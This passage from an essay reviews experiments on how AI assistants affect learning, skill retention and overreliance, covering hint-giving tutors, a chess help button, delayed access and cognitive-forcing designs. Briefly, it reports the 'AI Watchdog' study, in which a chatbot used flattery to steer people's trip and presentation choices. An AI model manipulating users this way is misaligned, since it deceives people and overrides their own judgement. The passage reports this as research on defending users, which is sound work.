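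In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), adults solved a puzzle based on Connect Four or Othello while talking to an assistant that would give them the next move if they asked. They then solved similar puzzles alone. Players who explained their own thinking to the assistant tended to do better on the later puzzles (r = 0.36), while those who asked directly for solutions tended to do worse (r = −0.22). These correlations are weak to moderate, and the first may arise partly because players who already understood something of the puzzle had more thinking to explain.

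These comparisons all have the same weakness as the one with fractions. People who copy may differ from people who ask questions, and might have done worse even without AI. A better test would vary how easily people can get help and assign them to each condition at random. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) did this in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, with 124 adults who had to put six objects in order using logical clues. For 20 minutes, some could ask a simulated AI to reveal one object's position. A correct solution earned one point, and each request deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point.

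People who paid the lower price made about twice as many requests, 6.7 on average compared with 3.3, though the difference could be due to chance. When the AI was gone, they were just as accurate as the others but slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 87 for those who had paid the higher price and 92 for those who had never had AI. So cheap help seems to have made people slower later on, while slightly more expensive help did not. The researchers also estimated that people improved more if they spent a greater share of their time working before asking for help, and that the number of requests made no difference once they accounted for that share, but these are again correlations.

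An earlier puzzle experiment suggests that giving away less of the answer isn't always safer. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested 132 adults, 90 of whom could ask an AI for help once per puzzle. The AI revealed the position of one object to 47 of them and the positions of three objects to the other 43. When participants later worked alone, the three-position group did about as well as people who had never had AI. The one-position group did somewhat worse, although with fewer than 50 people in each group this could easily be chance. Seeing one position may interrupt someone's reasoning without showing them much about how the puzzle fits together.

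The average for the more generous AI hid a difference between stronger and weaker players. Those who had started out better placed 5.2 objects a minute correctly afterwards, compared with 4.8 for similar players who had never had AI. The weaker players placed 2.6, compared with 3.4. The weaker players had also asked for help sooner and more often. If this pattern holds more widely, instant answers may do the most harm to the people who most need to learn, even when the average shows no loss.

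Premise 2 is therefore true of only some uses of AI. People usually learn less when an assistant does the work that would have taught them something, and the Chinese homework study suggests that many pupils use AI this way when left to themselves. People who still do the thinking, or who study the answer and get feedback on it, can learn as much as they would have without AI, and sometimes more. The evidence that experts lose skills they already have is much thinner.

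### Whether people notice

People who wanted to learn could change how they used AI if they knew when it was holding back their learning, but the puzzle experiments give some reason to doubt that they know. In the earlier experiment, weaker players rated their own ability more highly when they had AI, although they tended to learn less. In the later one, when the researchers used players' earlier performance to predict how they would do alone, they overestimated those who had used AI and underestimated those who hadn't.

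The Middlebury students were better judges, at least after trying AI. It raised scores by 3.9 percentage points. Students who'd had access to it estimated 3.0, while those who had worked without it thought it would have raised their scores by 25.5. The students with access also rated their knowledge of the topic no higher than the control group did, although they scored better on the test. But the students gave these estimates just after taking a test without AI, and most users never take one. The manager who gets a correct standard deviation from his assistant every month doesn't take a test that would let him find out whether he could calculate one himself.

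## Whether assistants that hold back leave learners more capable

Copying seems to cause most of the harm when people learn with AI, so an obvious remedy is an assistant that gives them nothing to copy. Premise 3 is that this works. Testing it requires two comparisons. If students learn more with such an assistant than with a chatbot that answers everything, holding back reduces the harm. If they also learn more than students without any AI, the assistant makes them more capable. There is fairly good evidence that holding back reduces harm, at least for students practising problems, but poor evidence that it makes people more capable than they would be without AI.

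### Hints in a Turkish high school

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) compared three groups of mathematics students in Turkey, nearly a thousand students in all. In each session, the students first solved practice problems using their notes and textbook. During practice, one group also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. Another had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave hints instead of solutions. The control group had no AI. Everyone then took an exam without any help.

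| Compared with the control group | Grades in practice | Grades in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These percentages are relative to the control group's grades. If that group had averaged 40 out of 100 in both practice and the exam, the chatbot group would have averaged 59 in practice and 33 in the exam. The tutor group would have averaged 91 in practice and about 40 in the exam.

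So the tutor removed the harm without adding a gain. This supports premise 3, which requires only that holding back prevents a loss. But the result is disappointing, because the tutor group did more than twice as well as the control group during practice and then did no better alone than students who had only a textbook.

The two AI tools also differed in ways besides whether they gave answers. Teachers helped design the tutor, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, and Contractor and Reyes note that the teachers created its hints. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a web page about a simulation of the experiment, adds that the tutor's instructions included the solution to each problem. The ordinary chatbot had to work out the solutions itself and could mislead students when it got them wrong.

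The practice grades suggest that this mattered, because merely withholding correct answers would be unlikely to raise practice grades more than supplying them. Some of the 17% loss may therefore have come from bad explanations. Bastani and colleagues instead emphasise that students used the chatbot as a "crutch". Both explanations could be true, and a fourth group with an accurate chatbot that answered on request would have helped to separate them. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did, so wrong answers should now harm students less, but students also have more correct answers to copy.

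The exam took place in the same session as the practice, so the experiment can't show whether the chatbot group would still have been behind a week later. The experiment on fractions by Liu and colleagues has the same weakness.

Students who got hints still misjudged how much they had learned. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot thought they had learned as much as their peers. Those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better than the others, when they had only matched the control group.

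A restrained tutor may still help students learn more. Ahtisham and colleagues cite an experiment in a university physics course in which students learned more from a researcher-designed AI tutor than from active learning in class. But the experiment compared an AI tutor with a class, so it provides little evidence of how much of the benefit came from holding back answers.

### A help button for chess players

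Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani followed learners for much longer in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025). They recruited over 200 members of chess clubs to train on an app for 12 weeks, alongside their usual coaching. The players had good reasons to want to improve. They had already trained for at least a year and could earn bonuses of up to $150, according to *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026).

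*AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's website, describes how the app worked. Players faced a chess engine set to their own level. In certain important positions, an alert told them there was a best move to find, but not what it was. After they moved, the app either confirmed that they had found it or showed the move they had missed and explained why it mattered. Everyone got these alerts, but one randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted it.

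After 12 weeks, the players without the button had improved their performance by 64% and those with it by 30%, according to Poulidis in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that the gap persisted in tests some weeks after the training ended. That makes it harder to attribute the result to players' annoyance at losing the button.

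The experiment is mainly a test of who controls the help. In the important positions, players without the button had to choose a move before they saw the best one, which is a delay in the strict sense. They got no help in other positions. Players with the button could see the best move before choosing, in as many positions as they liked. The two groups therefore differed in how much help they got, when they got it and who decided. The result is strong evidence against an unlimited button for revealing moves, but it doesn't show that adding a delay to the button would have fixed the problem.

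Hamsa Bastani suggests making students wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting how many they can request, but the chess experiment tested neither idea. Murray and VanLehn's ten-second delay cut requests for help by two thirds without improving learning overall, which is a reason for caution.

Some of the gap may also be due to less practice. Players with the button completed 24% fewer training games, and many told the researchers that using it made the training less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games played, playing 24% fewer would turn a gain of 64% into one of about 49%, which accounts for 15 of the 34 points between the groups. If later games teach less than earlier ones, the missing games account for even less of the gap. So the players with the button probably also learned less from each game they did play.

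Poulidis reports that the losses came from requests for help in positions that were difficult but within the player's ability. Requests in trivial or hopelessly hard positions made little difference. Players chose when to press the button, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison between the groups. Still, the finding is plausible, and it suggests that an assistant could answer many requests freely without much harm. But the assistant would have to identify which problems a particular person could solve with some effort.

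The players knew that the button was bad for them. One told the researchers that using it "won't win me games against humans later on". Yet requests rose from about 5 a game in the first week to 11 in the last. Stronger players overused the button as much as weaker ones did. The button did less harm to those who had spent more hours a week on chess before the experiment, but they would still have done better without it.

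Even so, both groups improved, and Glessmer notes that both improved more than club members who hadn't taken part. Those non-participants weren't chosen at random, so keener players may have signed up. But it is quite possible that training with an answer button was better than not using the app at all.

### Making people wait

Few experiments have varied only when people get access to AI, and their results conflict. The results of the largest favored immediate access over waiting. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study several pages of an economics textbook. One group had only the text, another could also ask an AI tutor about it from the start, and a third could do so after ten minutes of reading. All then took a multiple-choice test without the text or the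 tutor and earned money for correct answers.

Fischer and colleagues predicted that the students who had to wait for the AI would do best. Instead, those with immediate access scored 0.34 standard deviations above the group without AI, while those who had to wait scored 0.13 above it, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap of 0.21 between the two AI groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066).

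Students with immediate access to the tutor read for nearly six minutes on average before asking anything, and they asked more as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor became available. Fischer and colleagues think the delay disrupted their studying because they had to save up questions instead of clearing up confusion as it arose. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

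The students favoured waiting. Those without AI said someone should read for about 17 minutes before turning to the tutor, and those with AI said about 15 and a half. The students who had to wait also enjoyed their preparation more than the group without AI, and they were as confident about the test as those with immediate access. If a company asked its users whether a delay helped them learn, they could say yes even if it hadn't.

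Rotter and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They had 105 students read three short texts about social media and self-image and answer multiple-choice questions on each. One group could use a chatbot throughout and another had no AI. For a third group, a program controlled when they could use the chatbot. Rotter and colleagues had trained this program on simulated students, rewarding it for giving access after failed attempts and penalising it for giving access too early.

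After a break spent drawing, all the students answered similar questions without AI. Those with timed access averaged 5.1 out of 8, compared with 4.0 for those who had the chatbot throughout, an effect size of 0.59. But the group that never had AI averaged 5.3.

Students with timed access also used the chatbot much less. They sent an average of 2.5 requests, compared with 11.3 in the group with constant access, and 43% of them never used it. They may have done better because they used AI less, regardless of the timing. Rotter and colleagues also assigned whole sessions to a single condition, and there were only nine sessions. If one session was noisy or full of strong readers, that would affect the result for its whole group.

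The two experiments may have produced conflicting results because their practice tasks differed. In the Berlin experiment, students had a text to understand and no exercises to hand in, so the tutor could do little except explain. In Rotter and colleagues' experiment, students could paste the practice questions into the chatbot, and the experimenter had strongly encouraged them to use it in any way they found helpful. This fits the evidence that ready answers do more harm when they replace the exercise than when they explain the material. So a delay that suits a student working on a problem set may get in the way of one reading a chapter.

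The hint-writing experiment by Singh and colleagues looks more favourable to delay at first. Students who wrote their own hint before seeing GPT-4's produced the best hints, but their hints weren't significantly better than those of students who could see GPT-4's hint whenever they liked. On the final test, the students who had to wait averaged 5.7 out of 10, the same as those without AI, while those with help on demand averaged 4.8.

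That gap would matter if real, but it could easily be due to chance. A misprint in the syllabus led some students to think the test was optional, and many didn't take it. The final analysis included 55 students, only 15 of whom had been in the group that had to wait.

The three experiments are easier to compare as effect sizes. Those for Singh and colleagues follow from the averages and standard deviations they report.

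| Test scores after delayed access to AI | Compared with immediate access | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | −0.21 | 0.13 |
| Rotter and colleagues | 0.59 | −0.07 |
| Singh and colleagues | 0.53 | −0.02 |

Only the 0.59 is statistically significant. The right-hand column is more discouraging for anyone who hopes a well-timed assistant will build skill, because none of these experiments shows that people who had to wait for AI learned reliably more than people who never had it.

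Delaying access to AI can also lead to worse work when time is short. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) compared people who had a language model from the start of an essay task with people who began on their own. Access from the start led to better essays when time was short, but tended to lead to worse ones when there was enough time. Given enough time, people who got the model late also showed less bias towards their own side of the argument than people who never got it. Because some people wrote their essays with AI, these results measure performance and can't show what anyone learned.

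### Tutors built on Productive Failure

None of these delays was a Productive Failure lesson. Reading a chapter for ten minutes isn't the same as trying to solve a problem, and the students in Berlin had no failed attempts for the tutor to discuss. Rotter and colleagues did base part of their program's rewards on Productive Failure, but the program unlocked an ordinary chatbot. Nothing required the chatbot to compare a student's wrong answers with the right one.

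Romain Puech, Kapur and colleagues came closer in *Towards the Pedagogical Steering of Large Language Models for Tutoring* (2024). Language models tend to reveal the solution quickly, so the researchers wrote software that steers the model turn by turn according to a teaching plan. They used it to build a prototype mathematics tutor that follows Productive Failure, and tried it with 17 high-school students in Singapore. The model followed the plan, but the trial was too small to show whether students learn more.

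To find out, researchers would need to compare three groups. The first would try a problem with such a tutor, which would then teach the concept using their attempts. The second would get equally good teaching before trying the problem, and the third would use an ordinary chatbot. If the first group beat only the third, the benefit might come from having a proper lesson in either order. Classroom research gives some reason to expect a small advantage over the second group too, at least for concepts in secondary-school mathematics. For now, the evidence that AI tutors work this way comes from research on human teachers.

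### When a student stays stuck

The simplest policy for a tutor that holds back is to keep asking questions when the student can't answer, and it has a poor record. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of it. In one, students who got questions without guidance learned no more than students who only read the material. In another, students learned no more from a tutor that taught by questioning than from direct help, and rated the tutor less helpful. In a third, pupils went from doing the minimum to refusing to take part.

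Ahtisham and colleagues' records of chemistry students suggest why questions stop working. When a student first got stuck, the next reply had a 51% chance of being fully correct if the tutor asked a prepared question, compared with 31% if the tutor didn't. By the fourth stuck reply in a row, the advantage of asking a question had shrunk from 20 percentage points to 3, while the advantage of pointing out the student's mistake had grown from 5 points to 12.

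In one problem, a sample of cobalt contained two kinds of atom, with masses of about 58.93 and 59.93. The student had to use the sample's average mass, 58.99, to find the proportion of heavier atoms. When the tutor asked how the three masses were related, one student guessed that the average was greater than the other two. Another question about the same relationship would probably have led to another guess. The tutor instead explained that the average had to lie between the two masses, then asked how this could help to find the proportions, which left most of the problem for the student to solve.

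After direct answers, students were slightly less likely to give a correct next reply at every stage. But this is a harsh test, since a student who has just read the answer may have little left to say. The tutor's responses also weren't chosen at random, and a correct reply isn't the same as lasting knowledge. Ahtisham and colleagues suggest, as an idea to test, that tutors start with questions, then address the mistake, and then work through part of the solution if necessary.

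Hou and colleagues built a tutor along these lines for people writing short Python programs. In one program, which calculates bus fares, the learner has to decide, for instance, whether a journey at exactly 9:00 counts as peak or off-peak. The tutor first names the decision and points to where the answer might be. If that doesn't help, it gives a more specific hint, and then works through a similar decision in a smaller problem. If the learner still can't decide, the tutor makes that one decision and moves on. As soon as the learner uses the help, the tutor goes back to the lightest kind.

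In the experiment, 131 adults each worked on three programs, using a different tutor for each. One tutor adjusted its help, one gave answers and wrote code on request, and one only asked questions unless the learner gave up or stayed stuck for too long.

| | Answers on request | Only asks questions | Adjusts its help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's effort (1 to 5) | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Learner's frustration (1 to 5) | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
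| Sessions in which the learner asked it to write code | 51% | 24% | 50% |
| Lines of code it wrote per session | 15 | 5 | 25 |
| Sessions in which it gave away the whole answer | 60% | 16% | 6% |

The tutor that adjusted its help wrote the most code, yet people reported working about as hard as they did with the tutor that only asked questions. Hou and colleagues explain this by separating the work a tutor does from the decisions it leaves to the learner. The tutor typed out the fare rules, but usually only after the learner had decided what they were. This distinction is useful to designers of assistants because a person may want to learn how to plan a program without wanting to type it.

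The experiment doesn't show whether anyone learned more, because everyone used all three tutors in one sitting and nobody was tested later without AI. The analysis also excludes 30 people who didn't finish all three programs. If frustration made some of them quit, the averages understate how frustrating the tutors were. Hou and colleagues mention another experiment in which an unrestricted assistant and a tutor that couldn't write code both improved people's performance on programming tasks, but neither increased what they knew afterwards. Their own tutor might help people learn more, but its lower frustration scores aren't evidence that it would.

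### Whether people ask for less help afterwards

Withholding answers is also meant to make learners less dependent on assistants, and test scores don't measure dependence. To find out whether a month of hints had made the girl less dependent, someone would have to give her an ordinary assistant again and see how often she used it for things she could do herself.

None of the experiments in this section did that. Bastani and colleagues took the AI away for the exam and measured what students could do alone. Fischer and colleagues and Rotter and colleagues did the same, testing everyone soon after the studying ended. Singh and colleagues tested students at the end of the course, but didn't check whether those who had waited for help later sought less of it.

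The chess experiment comes closest to answering this question. The rise from 5 requests a game to 11 is direct evidence that people can come to rely more on help while they have it, even when they want to improve. But the researchers didn't give the button to the other players afterwards, so it's unclear whether those players would have ignored it after 12 weeks of finding moves for themselves or been pressing it 11 times a game by the following month.

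The researchers also asked the players with the button what kind of training they would choose in future. The most popular choice, made by 40%, was to have no tips at all. That suggests these players could do without help, but the choice was hypothetical, so they didn't have to follow through on it. During the training, the players with the button had pressed it more and more, even though they knew it was bad for them.

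Other results suggest that habits don't change so easily. People asked Hou and colleagues' tutor to write code just as often when it made them think first as when it did so right away. The tutor that only asked questions got half as many such requests, but people may have learned that asking was pointless. Rotter and colleagues compared how much students' self-reported awareness of their own thinking when using AI had changed, and found no significant difference between groups. One student with timed access admitted being tempted to "answer wrong purposely" to unlock the chatbot.

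People who dislike a restriction may also get around it. Hou and colleagues cite a study of 885 students in which half turned off a tutor's restrictions when they had the option, and other studies in which students broke course rules by using unrestricted tools.

A proper test of dependence would randomly assign people to use a restrained assistant, an ordinary one, or no AI for a few months. Everyone would then get the ordinary assistant and a mix of tasks, some of which they could do alone and some they couldn't. Researchers would record how often people asked for help before trying, and whether they still asked when they needed it. The second measure matters because people who had come to find assistants annoying might ask less often and get more things wrong.

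## Whether delay stops people accepting wrong advice

An assistant that makes people think first might also protect them from its mistakes. This is a separate test of premise 3, because overreliance (accepting AI output when one shouldn't) concerns what people decide when they can see the AI's answer, regardless of what they could do without it. Researchers use the term *cognitive forcing* for interface rules that make people think before they see or accept advice, such as requiring them to make their own decision first. In the best-known experiment, such rules helped people reject wrong advice. Later results have been less encouraging, and people sometimes reject more good advice too.

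### Counting both kinds of mistake

A study has to count both how often people follow the AI when it is wrong and how often they reject it when it is right, because someone who ignored every suggestion would never over-rely on it. Rejecting correct advice is under-reliance, which *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes as understudied but potentially as harmful as over-reliance.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how the presentation of AI advice affects reliance, provides real figures. The AI was right in 75% of trials. For every 100 trials, people did the following:

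| | Followed the advice | Rejected the advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 54.2 | 20.8 | 75 |
| AI wrong | 15.3 | 9.7 | 25 |

People followed wrong advice 61% of the time (15.3 out of 25) and rejected right advice 28% of the time (20.8 out of 75). They had some ability to tell the two apart, since they rejected wrong advice more often (39% of the time) than right advice. But right advice was three times as common, so they still rejected about twice as much right advice as wrong. Even if every rejection of wrong advice led to the right decision, they would have been right in about 64 trials out of 100, compared with 75 if they had always followed the AI.

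A design can get people to follow more right advice just by making them more trusting, or to reject more wrong advice by making them less trusting. With the richest interface in this experiment, people followed 77% of the right advice and rejected 35% of the wrong advice. With the plainest, they followed 68% and rejected 44%.

Asking people for an answer before they see the AI's advice helps researchers see whether the advice changed their minds. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two measures that use this first answer. The *switch fraction* is how often people change their answer to match the AI's. The *weight of advice* is how far they move from their own number towards the AI's, as a fraction of the gap. If someone guesses that a jar holds 400 beans, hears 600 from the AI and settles on 500, the weight is 0.5. To judge whether changing an answer was wise, researchers also need to know which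 answer was closer to the truth.

Overreliance is harder to measure in writing, where there may be no single right answer. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, measured how closely the writing of 47 people matched an AI's suggestions. The suggestions contained no planted errors, so the overlap shows that they influenced people's writing, but not that people relied on them too much.

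### Three ways to make people think

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 American online workers photographs of meals. For each meal, the workers had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the other cases, it suggested replacing an ingredient that contained few carbohydrates.

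Some people saw the suggestion at once, with an explanation of how much carbohydrate the swap would save and how similar the flavours were. One version also showed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. Three forcing designs used the same suggestion and explanation. The first had people decide before seeing the advice and then let them revise their choice. The second made them wait 30 seconds while a message on the screen said the AI was processing the image. The third showed the advice only if they clicked a button.

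| Choosing which ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut overreliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people with forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI. The results were weaker for the whole task, which included choosing the replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised correct decisions from 3% to 9%, but the fall in overreliance from 30% to 26% could easily be due to chance.

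Forcing didn't make people more accurate overall. Their accuracy was 19 percentage points higher on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, which should have raised their total by nearly 5 points, but it rose by only 1. So they must have done about 5 points worse when the AI was right (67% compared with 72%, based on these rounded figures). Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, also point out that the forcing designs reduced reliance on correct advice.

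The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that having people decide first works better than making them wait for the advice or press a button to see it. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also rated them slightly lower on trust and preference on average, but those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people handled wrong advice best with the systems they trusted and liked least.

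Buçinca and colleagues also measured "need for cognition", which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised correct decisions on the whole task from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on this trait, and from 3% to 6% among those who scored low. But the two groups gained similar amounts (21 and 17 points) when choosing which ingredient to remove, so it is uncertain whether high scorers benefit more. Only the high scorers clearly liked and trusted the forcing designs less. If a company made forcing optional, they might be more likely to turn it off, even though they may benefit most from it.

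### What a first answer does

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. Someone who has settled on 10 and then reads 5 in a chatbot's reply has two answers to compare and can work out which one adds up. Someone without a first answer might just accept the 5, and might have accepted 10 just as easily if the chatbot had given that instead.

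*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) tested this idea on 130 British adults, using the bat-and-ball puzzle and another that tends to mislead people. Participants without ChatGPT got 33% right, those who could consult it from the start got 49%, and those who had a chance to answer before consulting it got 67%. People in the last group could skip the first answer, but almost nobody did.

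ChatGPT's replies were always correct, so the experiment shows that people who answered first made better use of good advice, but it can't show whether they would have resisted bad advice. Some of the gain may have come from having a second try, since no group answered twice without ChatGPT. People who answered first also requested about twice as many replies, 1.3 each compared with 0.6. That was sensible here, but it suggests that a delay may not make people ask for less help.

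Answering first can also make people less willing to accept a correct answer. Hussein Keke and colleagues draw on a theory in which noticing a conflict leads people either to consider the alternative or to look for reasons to keep their original answer. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) summarises research on human advice, which finds that people take less advice when they are confident in their first judgement. A person who is sure the ball costs 10 cents may therefore dismiss a correct reply.

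Some people will enter any answer to get to the advice. One student, for example, was tempted to answer wrongly on purpose to unlock a chatbot. A careless first answer gives them nothing useful to compare with the advice. People can also hesitate without checking the advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people working with a language model that supplied plausible falsehoods. Those who overrelied on it often copied whole paragraphs, and some accepted false information even after hesitating.

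### When language models give bad advice

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 Americans answer difficult questions, see advice from GPT-4o, and answer again. Some questions came from a law school admissions test, and the advice on these was wrong about half the time. One group got a plain answer with an explanation. Each of the other groups got one of three variations: a reminder to verify the answer, highlighting on the words with the highest model uncertainty, or an implicit answer that people had to work out themselves.

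| Law school questions where the advice differed from the first answer | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% |

Everyone in this experiment decided before seeing the advice, yet people who got the plain answer still switched to wrong advice more than half the time. Deciding first clearly wasn't enough by itself, but we can't tell how much it helped without a group that saw the advice immediately.

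Leaving the answer implicit resembles hinting, and it reduced overreliance. People also used good advice less often, 58% of the time rather than 66%, though that difference could be chance. In a second task, estimating how many beans were in a jar, implicit answers clearly reduced the use of good advice. The share of good advice that moved people's estimates fell from 91% to 67%, while the share of bad advice that moved them fell from 85% to 57%. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt. Some probably decided that the remaining calculation wasn't worth the trouble.

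The reminder was the only change that significantly improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, and only on the law school questions. Bo and colleagues doubt its effect would last, because people learn to ignore a warning that appears on every answer.

Results for writing are no clearer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for tasks such as summarising a news article. Three of the five plans contained a planted error. Before giving feedback, some people had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if an important step failed or changed, some did both, and some only clicked "Proceed".

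People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who considered what might change, but they didn't do significantly better than people who just clicked "Proceed". A company would need that second comparison before adding such a step. A further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks linked the assumptions exercise to less accurate feedback than no exercise. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think either exercise is better than none. Participants thought the what-if exercise was more helpful, although it had the highest rate of overreliance.

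*I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026) found that software engineers using a coding agent focused on the case where everything goes right and showed little analysis of how the agent worked or what it produced. The paper discusses forcing designs as a remedy, but draws on research into other tasks, including one where people had to analyse a video before seeing the AI's suggestions. This improved their trust in the AI and their impression of its efficiency, but those results don't show that they caught more errors.

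In a longer conversation, cognitive forcing may interfere with a warning that would otherwise work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) had 150 Americans plan a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used tactics such as flattery to steer them towards particular choices. Without protection, people followed 72% of these recommendations. A warning shown when the chatbot tried to steer them cut this to 54%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they did not do detectably better than people with no protection. With only 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. *AI Watchdog* also cites research by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce a biased AI's influence on decisions about mental health emergencies.

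So premise 3 has mixed support on overreliance. Making people pause, or decide for themselves first, can help them reject some wrong advice, but not reliably, and there is less evidence that it improves their decisions overall.

### A better decision without a lesson

Even when forcing stops people from accepting wrong advice, they may learn nothing from it. Someone in the meal experiment could use the 30-second wait to pick an ingredient she already knew was high in carbohydrates, then reject the AI's suggestion when it named a different one. That would improve her choice without teaching her anything about nutrition. Buçinca and colleagues measured decisions made with the AI and didn't later test whether people chose better meals without it.

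The aim of stopping people from accepting wrong advice can diverge widely from the aim of helping them learn when advice is available on request. Buçinca and colleagues treated requesting advice as a mild form of forcing, because people otherwise saw the advice without asking. But the chess players who had a button that revealed the best move improved much less over 12 weeks of training.

Wu and colleagues' study of logic puzzles has the opposite limitation. It tested people's skill after the AI was gone, but the AI's help had always been correct, so the study did not test whether people would accept a wrong answer. Even if the girl learned standard deviation thoroughly, she could still copy a wrong figure from an assistant when she was in a hurry.

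Teaching people about AI may not stop them from accepting its wrong advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment in which warning people in advance about AI as a source made them trust it less in general, but didn't reduce how much its specific false claims influenced their reasoning.

### The price of each error caught

Forced checking takes time on every answer but can help only when the AI is wrong. In the meal experiment, forcing produced 19 more right ingredient choices for every 100 wrong suggestions. If an AI is wrong a quarter of the time, that is one extra right choice in about 21 meals. With a 30-second wait per meal, people would wait about ten and a half minutes for each extra right choice, or nearly four and a half hours if the AI were wrong only 1% of the time.

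The good advice people reject matters too. If forcing always lowered accuracy by 5 points when the AI was right and raised it by 19 when the AI was wrong, it would make people less accurate overall once the AI's error rate fell below about 21%. This is a rough calculation from one experiment, and people would probably reject good advice less often if the AI were more accurate. But as errors become rarer, the same check catches fewer of them, even though people have to do it every time. They may also stop taking it seriously. *Who Does What?* mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians as one way forcing can backfire.

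Four and a half hours of waiting might be worthwhile if it prevented a fatal dose of a drug, but it would not be worthwhile for choosing a salad. The value of a delay also depends on how hard the answer is to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat checking as something people do when the benefit seems worth the effort. The warehouse manager can check his standard deviations in seconds if the assistant shows that every delivery time is 1 day from the average for one supplier and 3 days for the other, so making him wait 30 seconds first would take longer than the check.

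Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. To do that, an assistant would need to estimate accurately when it might be wrong and how a particular person would respond. Showing people the AI's confidence may not be enough, since those who saw it in the meal experiment did no better than those who saw only the AI's explanation.

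## Where classroom findings fail to carry over to adult users

To delay answers only when that helps, an assistant would also have to know whether the person wants to learn. This question rarely comes up in a classroom, because all the pupils are there to learn, even those who don't want to be. Many of the adults covered by premise 4 just want to get something done.

### What people ask assistants for

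OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on how people use their assistants, ChatGPT and Claude. These figures don't show how many users want to learn, so we have to use the closest categories instead.

| What the researchers counted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages asking for tutoring or teaching | 2024–25 | 10% |
| Claude conversations about coursework | November 2025 | 19% |
| Claude conversations about coursework | February 2026 | 12% |
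| Claude conversations that mainly produced an explanation | Spring 2026 | 17% |

The first figure comes from Chatterji and colleagues, a team that included OpenAI economists. The coursework figures are from Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report*, and the drop between them is partly due to school holidays and new users. The last figure is from Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report*.

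So perhaps a tenth to a fifth of requests have something to do with learning. The share across all uses of AI may well be lower, because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, covers only accounts that individuals manage, not company accounts or the coding tool Codex. OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably understates business and technical use.

The mix also depends on who is asking and where. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something at work as they are elsewhere. People over 35 are sending a growing share of messages in nearly every country, but students are still a large group. Contractor and Reyes cite figures showing that college-age users send nearly half of all ChatGPT messages, and that over a quarter of those relate to learning. Learning messages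 from this age group alone would therefore make up about an eighth of all messages. That is more than the 10% that Chatterji and colleagues counted as tutoring across all ages, so the two counts must define learning differently.

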